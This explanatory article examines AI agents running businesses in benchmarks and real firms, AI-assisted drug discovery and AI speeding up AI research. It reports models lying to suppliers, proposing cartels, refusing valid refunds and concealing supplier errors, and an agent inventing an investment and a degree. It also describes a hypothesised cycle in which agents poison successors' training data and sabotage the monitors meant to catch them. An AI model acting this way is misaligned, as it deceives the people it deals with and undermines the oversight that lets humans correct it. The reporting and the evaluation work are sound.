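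Claude Fable 5, the model Luna was using at Andon Market in July, returned to the earlier behavior. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about a lower offer and planned to make a competitor depend on it for goods so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was the only model to propose a cartel in five Arena games. Opus 4.8 agreed to join when invited, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

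Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations of its own, 12 times each. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine runs and Opus 4.8 in four. Even this is weak evidence of a difference, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Andon Labs checked for this and found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordinating prices was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

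Fable 5 also argued itself out of its own objections. It rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then in the same run considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is most harmful.

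Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 often showed that they knew they were in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. This is the most serious objection to reading the tests as a forecast, since a model that cheats in what it takes to be a game may not cheat in a real business. According to Inc. Russia, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs accepts that people can usually tell a game from real life, but says nobody has yet shown that current models can.

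Evidence from real businesses is mixed. The Qwen agent sent its false invoices to real people, but Luna was too lenient with its real staff, both before and after the switch to Fable 5.

In July, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, TechFeed reports. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, the model invented competing offers to get lower prices from suppliers. It sold goods wholesale to its rivals at a discount on condition that they charge the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It never lied directly to a customer, but it ignored valid refund requests. Anthropic's finding and Andon Labs' may both be right, since a model can be honest in most conversations and still lie when that would lower its costs.

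### The September models: no cartels, but false quotes

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in the September games, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it sent a new supplier a list of prices it claimed to have been paying. Each was about 79% of the real price. For example, it listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95 when it had paid about $1.20.

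In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The lie saved 35 cents per soda, or $35 on an order of 100.

Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers and refused most refund requests. It wrote in its notes that its policy was to keep quiet when a supplier mistakenly sent the same shipment twice. This makes the conduct harder to correct, because an agent that rereads its notes will treat a past decision to conceal something as a standing rule.

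GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The older GPT-5.5 had quoted real prices when negotiating, and Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied.

### Does ruthlessness pay?

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, both alone and in the Arena. Most of its losses had little to do with honesty, although it is the best example for the view that honesty costs money. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices, called this "premium positioning" and refused to lower the price when sales stopped.

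Opus 4.8 also seems to have thought too much. On its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. That filled its record sooner, so the control program had to replace older parts with summaries more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget more. It did much better on a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than its predecessor in several kinds of agent work. For example, it was less resistant to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads.

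Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers, talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the lies and how much from persistence.

GPT-6 Astra is the best counterexample, with the highest score of all and no reported lies. The Arena results also suggest that ruthlessness doesn't help. Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its five games and finished last, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relays a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an obvious interest in the result. When each model ran a machine alone, however, Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 and GPT-5.5 only $7,524.

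Press reports have made Opus 5's misconduct look more profitable than it was. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present $11,182 as its result in the competition, but it earned that sum in the single-player version. In the July Arena, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. The single-player version has no competitors to collude with, so refusing to collude can't explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in it.

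Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 only about $108 a game compared with Sol, or 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total, while Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty, which may have been true in the simulation. A real shop could easily lose as much as Opus 5 saved through bad reviews and disputed card payments.

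The lies to suppliers are harder to dismiss, because they lowered the price in at least two of the cases Andon Labs describes. The scores show that skill matters more than ruthlessness, since Astra beat every model that lied, but Astra might have earned even more by lying. To measure how much money honesty costs, one would have to run the same model many times, with and without a rule against lying and price-fixing, and compare the balances.

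TechRepublic recommends putting such rules into every agent's instructions. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. But Fable 5 said it would not fix prices and later proposed doing so, so an owner would be unwise to rely on instructions alone.

A person approving outgoing emails would catch an explicit proposal to fix prices but might miss a false quote, because "my current supplier charges $1.00" looks like any other line in a negotiation. The control program could check each price the agent quotes against the firm's purchase records before the email goes out. This would have stopped the false $1.00 soda quote, but not an invented offer from a supplier the firm had never dealt with.

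## AI that starts or buys businesses: raising and growing capital

The agents in Vending-Bench began with a vending machine and $500 from the testers. Real owners have to raise the money themselves and choose a business to put it into. An AI system that was good at raising and investing capital could turn a small sum into a large firm. In late 2026, Andon Labs and Skyfall AI both tried this with real companies.

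### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of capital is retained profit, which the owners leave in the business instead of paying themselves. An AI manager adds to it by raising sales or costing less than the staff it replaces.

AI could greatly reduce the money a new company needs from investors, which would let the founder keep more of the company. Suppose a founder must pay three employees $8,000 a month each for a year before the first sale, a total of $288,000. If the company is worth $1 million including the new money, the investors will want about 29% of it. The AI at Andon Market cost about $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. To raise that amount at the same valuation, the founder would give up less than 5%. This assumes that the AI can do the work of all three employees, and the founder would still have to pay for rent, inventory and advertising.

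Lenders are repaid with interest but don't earn more if the firm does well, so they care mainly about whether it will survive. They look at past accounts and often want collateral or a guarantee from the owner. An AI agent can prepare the application and forecasts quickly, but it has nothing of its own to pledge, so a person or an established company still has to back the loan.

A firm can also buy another company along with its products and customers. Say a small software company costs $400,000 and earns $100,000 a year after paying its contractors $60,000. A buyer who replaces the contractors with AI that costs $20,000 a year raises the profit to $140,000. If the next buyer also pays four times the yearly profit, the company is worth $560,000. Part of that gain comes at the contractors' expense, and the gain disappears if the software starts to fail and customers leave.

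When a firm reinvests its profits, small differences in return lead to large differences in capital over time. A sum C that grows at a yearly rate r becomes C × (1 + r)ⁿ after n years. Over ten years, $1 million grows to about $2.6 million at 10% a year and about $6.2 million at 20%.

An owner who expects AI to raise the annual return from 10% to 20% has a reason to deploy it early. If the owner spends the first year on tests, at the old 10%, $1 million grows to $5.7 million after ten years, about $0.5 million less than with immediate deployment. But if an untested system loses half the capital in one of the ten years, the owner ends up with $2.6 million, about the same as at 10% without AI. If tests would reliably prevent such a loss, they are worth their cost when the chance of one during the ten years is above roughly one in seven. These figures hold only if the firm can keep reinvesting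 its profits at the same return, which an office vending machine, for example, cannot.

### Pion, a platform for AI-run companies

On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform on which AI agents run real companies. The agents get a secure computer, email, a telephone, a web browser and banking. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the owner sets a general direction and deals with a single agent, Andonos, which assigns tasks to the others and keeps them on course. The owner can step in at any level, but the agents keep working if nobody does.

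Andon Labs had already used Pion for more than a year to run its own vending machines, shop, café and radio stations. iXBT reports that the businesses on Pion still lose money. Andon Labs also offers grants to some outside teams to try the platform.

Andon Labs gives an unusual reason for building Pion in its launch text, which *Andon Labs lance Pion* reproduces in French. The company once worked only on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether an AI could remove its own safeguards or run a large phishing campaign. It worried most about AI gathering resources by running businesses, because an AI with its own goals could use a company to amass money for them. It created Vending-Bench to measure that ability, and when a new model sets a record on it, the staff feel a mixture of horror and delight.

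Andon Labs argues that the public and policymakers need to know how well AI can run businesses. It also expects AI-run firms to make goods radically cheaper, provided that people control the firms and the models are aligned with what people want. Opening Pion to outsiders helps inform the public and policymakers, but it also puts more agents to work on the activity that worries the company. For now the agents' losses limit the danger, because an agent that loses money can't build up resources unless somebody keeps refilling its account.

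### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses on Pion, with $1,000 per business. The models had to come up with the ideas themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the main rules: the agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers could not get by just asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

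All 15 lost money, $2,742 altogether. The medians below come from the individual results that Andon Labs published.

| Model | Developer | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0 | $0 | $89 | $64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 11 | $698 | $203 | $134 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1 | $128 | $256 | $273 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten it. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, although the rules forbade it.

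Fable looks better when revenue is compared with spending. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. That is 41 cents of revenue per dollar spent, compared with nine cents for Neon and nothing for Astra. Half of Fable's loss came from one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales worth $338 but lost $503. Fable's most frequent customers included builders who needed energy reports for their permits.

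All 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, while Faisal puts the usual rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At 1.7%, eleven sales would take roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, that many clicks would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640 in revenue, nearly enough to cover what Fable spent. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, if the extra orders would have cost little to fulfil.

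But the losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, seven agents used about $2,800 worth of AI in 72 hours, or $400 each. At that rate, AI would have cost the 15 businesses another $6,000, more than twice their reported loss. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different models and set-ups.

Three days is long enough to show that an agent can set up a website, take payments and persuade strangers to buy. The agents at Bottleneck Labs managed less than that, sending 2,797 emails and attracting 11 genuine visitors. But three days is far too short to show whether a business would last. A good new firm can lose money in its first week because it pays for its website and advertising before customers have had time to come back. The holiday season also helped some ideas, such as Fable's Santa Picked Up, that would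 sell little in March. And with five businesses per model, one bad idea can change the ranking.

Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to make up a birth date because that would be "a false statement about identity". An agent has no birth date, so when a form requires one, it must lie, give up or ask a person to step in. Banks and payment companies ask for such details to know whom they are dealing with, and Neon was more independent partly because it ignored that purpose.

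### Steve-001 and the businesses Skyfall bought

Buying a firm avoids the hardest problem in Andon Labs' test, which was finding the first customers. Skyfall AI's plan to buy a small online business became public in July 2026. The company aimed to double the business's revenue within six months. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Skyfall had bought three businesses by 9 November and that a network of agents called Steve-001 runs them.

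Steve keeps a computer-code model of how a business's customers, revenue and costs affect one another. Before acting, it can simulate its options, such as a cheap advertising campaign that brings many visitors or a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers. Afterward, it compares the result with the forecast and adjusts the model. It can also rewrite its own instructions and code. During a website update, two of its agents kept passing a task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve responded by having a coordinating agent settle such disputes.

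The owner decides how much of this needs human approval. Under the system that Skyfall AI describes in its press release, a program checks each proposed action against the owner's rules and against others that the system has learnt. The action then falls into one of four groups:

- Steve carries it out.
- Steve carries it out and notifies the owner.
- Steve waits for the owner's approval.
- The program blocks it.

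An owner might let Steve refund up to $30 without asking and require approval for anything larger. The owner would also need to set a daily limit on total refunds, or Steve could pay out $3,000 in a hundred $30 refunds. The owner may never have read the rules Steve has learnt, so those deserve more attention than the rules the owner wrote.

Skyfall's publicity is inconsistent about how independent Steve is. Its press release calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive and invites founders to let it run their products "100% autonomously", but also says that a human owner sets the goals and makes the business-critical decisions. Kaheer Suleman, Skyfall's technical chief, says in Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* that people should always remain responsible to some extent.

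The first business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. The second business's monthly revenue was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it, and Steve had been running the third for only a week. All these figures come from Skyfall, which keeps the businesses anonymous.

The 127.7% is growth in revenue, and profit may have fallen. A business that took in $1,000 a month would now take in $2,277, but if Steve spent an extra $1,500 a month on advertising, the owner would be $223 a month worse off. Some of the growth may also have come before Steve took over, because Skyfall measured it over a quarter and Steve had run the business for "over two months".

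Even a rise in profit would not show that Steve caused it. Skyfall chose which companies to buy and may have picked one that was about to grow. Any new owner with fresh money might also have done as well. A fair test would randomly assign half of a group of similar businesses to Steve and half to human managers with the same budget, then compare profits after all costs, including AI.

The comparison matters for the second business because the press release says that its revenue had declined for five years and has now "stabilized". If the decline had been 15% a year, revenue would have dropped by about 3% in two and a half months if nothing had changed. Steve may have stopped the decline, but the 3% figure cannot show that.

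Skyfall's own research gives another reason for caution. The company built a simulated amusement park and found that human players ran it several times better than the leading AI agents did. But HotNews.ro's *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere* reports that Sam Pasupalak, another founder, told Forbes that AI's success in a similar game had given the company confidence to move on to real firms. The finding and his claim are compatible if Skyfall's own system plays better than the agents it tested.

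Skyfall plans to expand before it has longer-term results. It has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups, and Pasupalak hopes to automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps in 2027. People who worked at the purchased firms may lose their jobs. Stanciuc cites a report that Skyfall would offer any staff a "generous departure package".

### Investors who talk to an agent

Firms have begun to use AI to raise capital. Lyzr, which sells AI agents to other companies, used one of its own while seeking $100 million at a valuation of about $500 million. Dina (2026), in *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*, reports that the agent dealt with more than 130 investors. It answered their questions, helped write investment memos and tracked which slides each investor looked at longest.

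People still handled the final talks and the closing, according to Inc. Russia. In July 2026 the round had not officially closed and Lyzr had not named a lead investor. The agent probably saved the founders a good deal of repetitive work, but it is impossible to say whether it brought in any money they would not have raised anyway. Lyzr also sells agents, so it gains publicity from saying that one helped.

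Investors are also backing companies that promise to run on AI. *Autonomous AI Companies* (2026), a guide by the web agency Noqta, says that the startup Polsia raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation with one employee. A competitor, NanoCorp, offers to create a company from a single prompt. According to Y Combinator's *NanoCorp*, an agent then tries to maximise revenue and avoid bankruptcy "with no human intervention".

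Noqta reports that people had started 11,000 companies on NanoCorp by May 2026 and gives a yearly revenue of $800,000, or about $73 per company. If that revenue is what NanoCorp charges its users, it isn't evidence that the companies earned anything. Starting a company has become very cheap, but the number of companies started is a poor measure of capital formation.

### The investment that Kyle made up

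An agent that talks to investors can mislead them. Evan Ratliff staffed his startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents and shared the top job with one called Kyle. Rock-Torcivia reports that the agent falsely claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment and that Kyle had a degree from Stanford. Ratliff told Scientific American, in *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, that the company had raised nothing, although Kyle had been pitching to investors and had "had some good conversations".

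Nobody invested, so no investor lost money, but such a claim could do harm. The agent could later recall the invented investment as a fact and put the sum into a presentation. An investor who reads it might assume that somebody else has already examined the company and found it worth a million dollars or more, and so check less carefully and pay a higher price. The money would then go to a weaker firm than the investor intended, and a more honest startup might go without.

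Checking Kyle's background online might not have helped. HurumoAI's agents wrote their own LinkedIn profiles, and Kyle gained more than 300 connections there. Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew it was an AI. LinkedIn invited Kyle to speak to its staff by video, then banned it the next day.

The problem gets worse as the number of answers grows. An agent that answers ten questions from each of 130 investors gives 1,300 answers. At an error rate of 1%, 13 would be false, and at Ratliff's estimate of 10%, 130 would be. His set-up may have been much worse than Lyzr's. Even a careful founder, though, would struggle to read every answer before it went out.

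Kyle seems to have invented its facts for no particular purpose, but an agent told to raise as much money as possible would have a reason to lie. In Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 falsely told suppliers that it was already getting lower prices. An agent raising capital could similarly tell an investor that "another fund has offered us better terms." If it also knows which slides the investor studied longest, it can choose the lie that the investor is most likely to care about.

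In 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the head of the shopping app Nate, with fraud for allegedly saying that AI powered the business when people were doing the work by hand (Morris, 2025, *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud*). AI-run companies have a similar incentive to hide human work, because investors who want to fund autonomous firms will pay more for a company that seems to need no staff.

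It is less clear who is at fault when an agent makes the false statement and no person knew about it. A Canadian case suggests that the company cannot simply blame the software. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but a tribunal in British Columbia made it pay (D'Souza, 2026, *Principals*). That was a small consumer dispute, though, and proving securities fraud in the US generally also requires showing that the seller knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. A founder who knows that an agent invents a tenth of its claims, and lets it write to investors unchecked, would have trouble denying recklessness.

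An automatic check against the firm's records, like the one for price quotes, would have caught Kyle's false claim of a seven-figure investment, because the company's bank account would have shown no such deposit. It would not catch a false claim that talks with a large customer are going well, since somebody would have to call the customer to find out.

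## Inventing products: a drug found with AI and Google's self-improving software

AI inventions reach the market at very different speeds because some take much longer to test than others. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find a drug for lung scarring, but it takes years to find out whether a new drug works, and this one is still years from approval. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system called AlphaEvolve that writes better software for Google's own data centres, where Google can test each new version automatically.

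### How AI chose a target and designed a molecule

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs and kills many people who have it. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it. The search for a new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein whose activity a drug could change. Earlier targets had not led to effective treatments, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper in which Insilico's researchers described their own target.

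An Insilico program called PandaOmics looked for a better target. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that the researchers trained its models on biological data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific reports and trial results. They then kept only the targets for which a new, patentable drug seemed feasible. The patent requirement helped the company more directly than patients, since an old target might have worked as well, but few firms would pay for years of trials without a patent.

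Insilico chose TNIK from the resulting shortlist, an enzyme that helps switch on the cells that make scar tissue. A second program, Chemistry42, designed a molecule called rentosertib to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the AI generated molecules that could attach to one spot on the enzyme, and the design included a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby.

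Insilico took about 18 months to go from searching for a drug target to having a molecule worth preparing for human trials. A senior vice president quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026) also credits AI with reducing the cost. The clearest saving is in the search for the drug, but the company still has to recruit, treat and examine every patient in the trials.

### Why patients still have to wait

Researchers first tested rentosertib for safety in 78 healthy volunteers. They then ran a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China, and Nature Medicine published the results in 2025. Patients were randomly assigned to four groups of about 18. Three groups took rentosertib for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. All could stay on their usual medicines. Rare side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

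The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 mL.

A gap of this size is promising, but groups of 18 are small. If individual patients' results typically differ from their group's average by 200 mL, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of 200 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or about 67 mL. A useless drug would then produce a gap of at least 119 mL, in either direction, about one time in 13. With 160 patients in each group, the standard error would be only 22 mL, and chance would be very unlikely to produce the same gap.

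The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib should enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that 47 Chinese centres are taking part and that the main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. Insilico announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 under favourable conditions, which would be in 2029 or 2030.

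AI can't shorten 52 weeks of treatment. Insilico has another program that predicts how trials will turn out, which may help the company choose which ones to run, but regulators want results from patients. Even if AI had found rentosertib in a single day, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner.

Insilico can earn money from its ability to invent drugs before anyone knows whether rentosertib works. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of about $106 million and an adjusted profit of more than $51 million, mostly from licences and joint projects with other drug companies. One small trial is not enough for it to sell rentosertib itself to patients.

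### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. Take a program that distributes 100 computing jobs among a company's servers:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple program that already works, along with an automatic test called the evaluator. The first program needs 20 servers.
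2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and changes parts of their code.
3. The evaluator runs every new version. One needs 19 servers and another needs 22. A third needs only 15 but loses two of the jobs, so the evaluator rejects it.
4. The best correct versions go into a database, and the model starts the next round from them.

The system also keeps some programs that differ from the best ones in length or complexity. Otherwise every version might soon resemble the first good one, and the search would miss better solutions of a different kind.

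When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that a scheduling method the system had found was recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one routine used in training Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's other uses.

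AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and proposes code that makes the next version of Gemini cheaper to train, so the software is self-improving in a limited sense. People still choose the problem and write the test.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve how Google's own AI chips run a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decoding it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out what the test should reward. Designing a test can therefore take a lot of work even when running it takes little. For example, if a delivery company rewarded only short routes, the best-scoring program might leave out customers who live far away.

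### How the cost of testing governs the speed of deployment

An inventor who tests ideas until one works can expect to pay c/p, where c is the cost of testing one idea and p is the chance that it succeeds. If a software test costs 10 cents and one program in 5,000 is an improvement, each success would cost $500 on average. If a drug trial costs $20 million and one drug in four succeeds, each success would cost $80 million on average and take years.

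A firm with a cheap and accurate test can use an AI system that is wrong 4,999 times out of 5,000, because the test filters out the failures and the firm only has to trust the test. Luna, the manager of Andon Market, has no such test. Nothing scores its emails before suppliers read them, and it may take months of sales to show whether the shop stocked too many candles.

Software is also easier to withdraw than a drug. If a new scheduling program fails, Google can restore the old one and will bear most of the loss itself, whereas withdrawing a drug doesn't undo a patient's liver damage. It is therefore often reasonable to use AlphaEvolve's programs immediately, provided that the test covers the conditions they will meet. A program that passes on last month's jobs may still fail during a rare surge in demand.

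Progress can still be slow when ideas are cheap to test. The evaluators at METR tested six AI models on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The AI models started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR published these results in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

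### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to hand this kind of work to AI on a large scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its software. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, however. METR (2026) notes that one Claude model, Mythos, increased the lines of code merged at Anthropic eightfold, while staff estimated their productivity gain at closer to fourfold. METR advises caution even about those estimates.

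The models' rate of improvement is a more direct measure. In November 2026 METR estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These figures come from a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Anthropic redacted some key findings, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

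The estimate relies on scores in standard tests, which favour tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than these tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had implied. AI may be speeding up the parts of research with clear answers much more than the rest.

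### What the pretraining loss shows

OpenAI publishes another measure, the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it 47% would have a loss of 0.76.

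OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's models on internal code that it kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

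The loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it leaves out any gains from later stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it excludes the effects of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were nearly three years apart. Much of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

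The loss also cannot show who made the improvement. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If gw is right, part of the jump was a one-off, and the loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up.

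OpenAI nevertheless thinks that AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The company doubts that research on understanding and monitoring AI will move fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

### Errors that pass into the next product

A bad scheduling program wastes computer time until somebody replaces it, but a bad AI researcher can also damage the next AI model, because it helps write that model's training data and the tests it must pass. If an AI agent writes 10,000 practice problems for its successor and gets 200 of the answers wrong, the successor may learn those mistakes and repeat them when it writes problems for the model after that.

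An unwanted aim could spread in the same way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this a "misalignment cycle". An agent with such an aim could tamper with the training data so that its successor shares the aim, then sabotage the tests that might reveal it. Each generation would be more capable than the last and therefore harder to catch. They warn that people could eventually lose control of AI development.

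The full cycle is hypothetical, but some of its conditions already exist. AI agents have tried to hack outside companies and government websites, and standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. Such tests are a poor substitute for AlphaEvolve's evaluator, because it is much easier to check that a program loses no computing jobs than that a model has no hidden aims.

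People check very little of this work themselves. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of these, which is at most one in a million of all records. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, which should help staff find the worst cases. But a monitor can miss the same problems as the agent it watches, as Seymour Cash did with Claudius in Anthropic's office shop.

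A problem can also continue after it is found. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegation of research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Delegation is least advanced for decisions, since people still set the general direction and approve the most important steps. But the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In one project AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

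An agent that chooses a company's experiments decides what the company will learn. One with unwanted aims could favour designs that are hard to monitor, or waste the safety research budget on studies that lead nowhere. Even a well-meaning agent could neglect safety research if its owner judges it by measurable progress, because it then has reason to choose experiments that are easy to score automatically, such as attempts to speed up training. Research into whether a model is trustworthy is rarely easy to score this way, so it might get less computing time even if nobody decided that it should.

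Human approval may not correct this. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Approval is also slow. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so a ten-hour session would take about two hours without the waiting. In the rentosertib trial, the length of the treatment and the regulator largely determine how long Insilico must wait. An AI company can shorten its own wait by asking people less often, and it will be tempted to if a rival might get ahead.

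Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant deliberate flaws in their agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Apollo Research has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors, but neither company has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

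## AI that trades and moves money

A trading firm learns within minutes or days whether a trade made money, but the result of a single trade is mostly luck, so it often misleads the firm about whether the decision was good. Google can test AlphaEvolve's programs just as quickly, using an accurate evaluator.

### Where a trading advantage comes from

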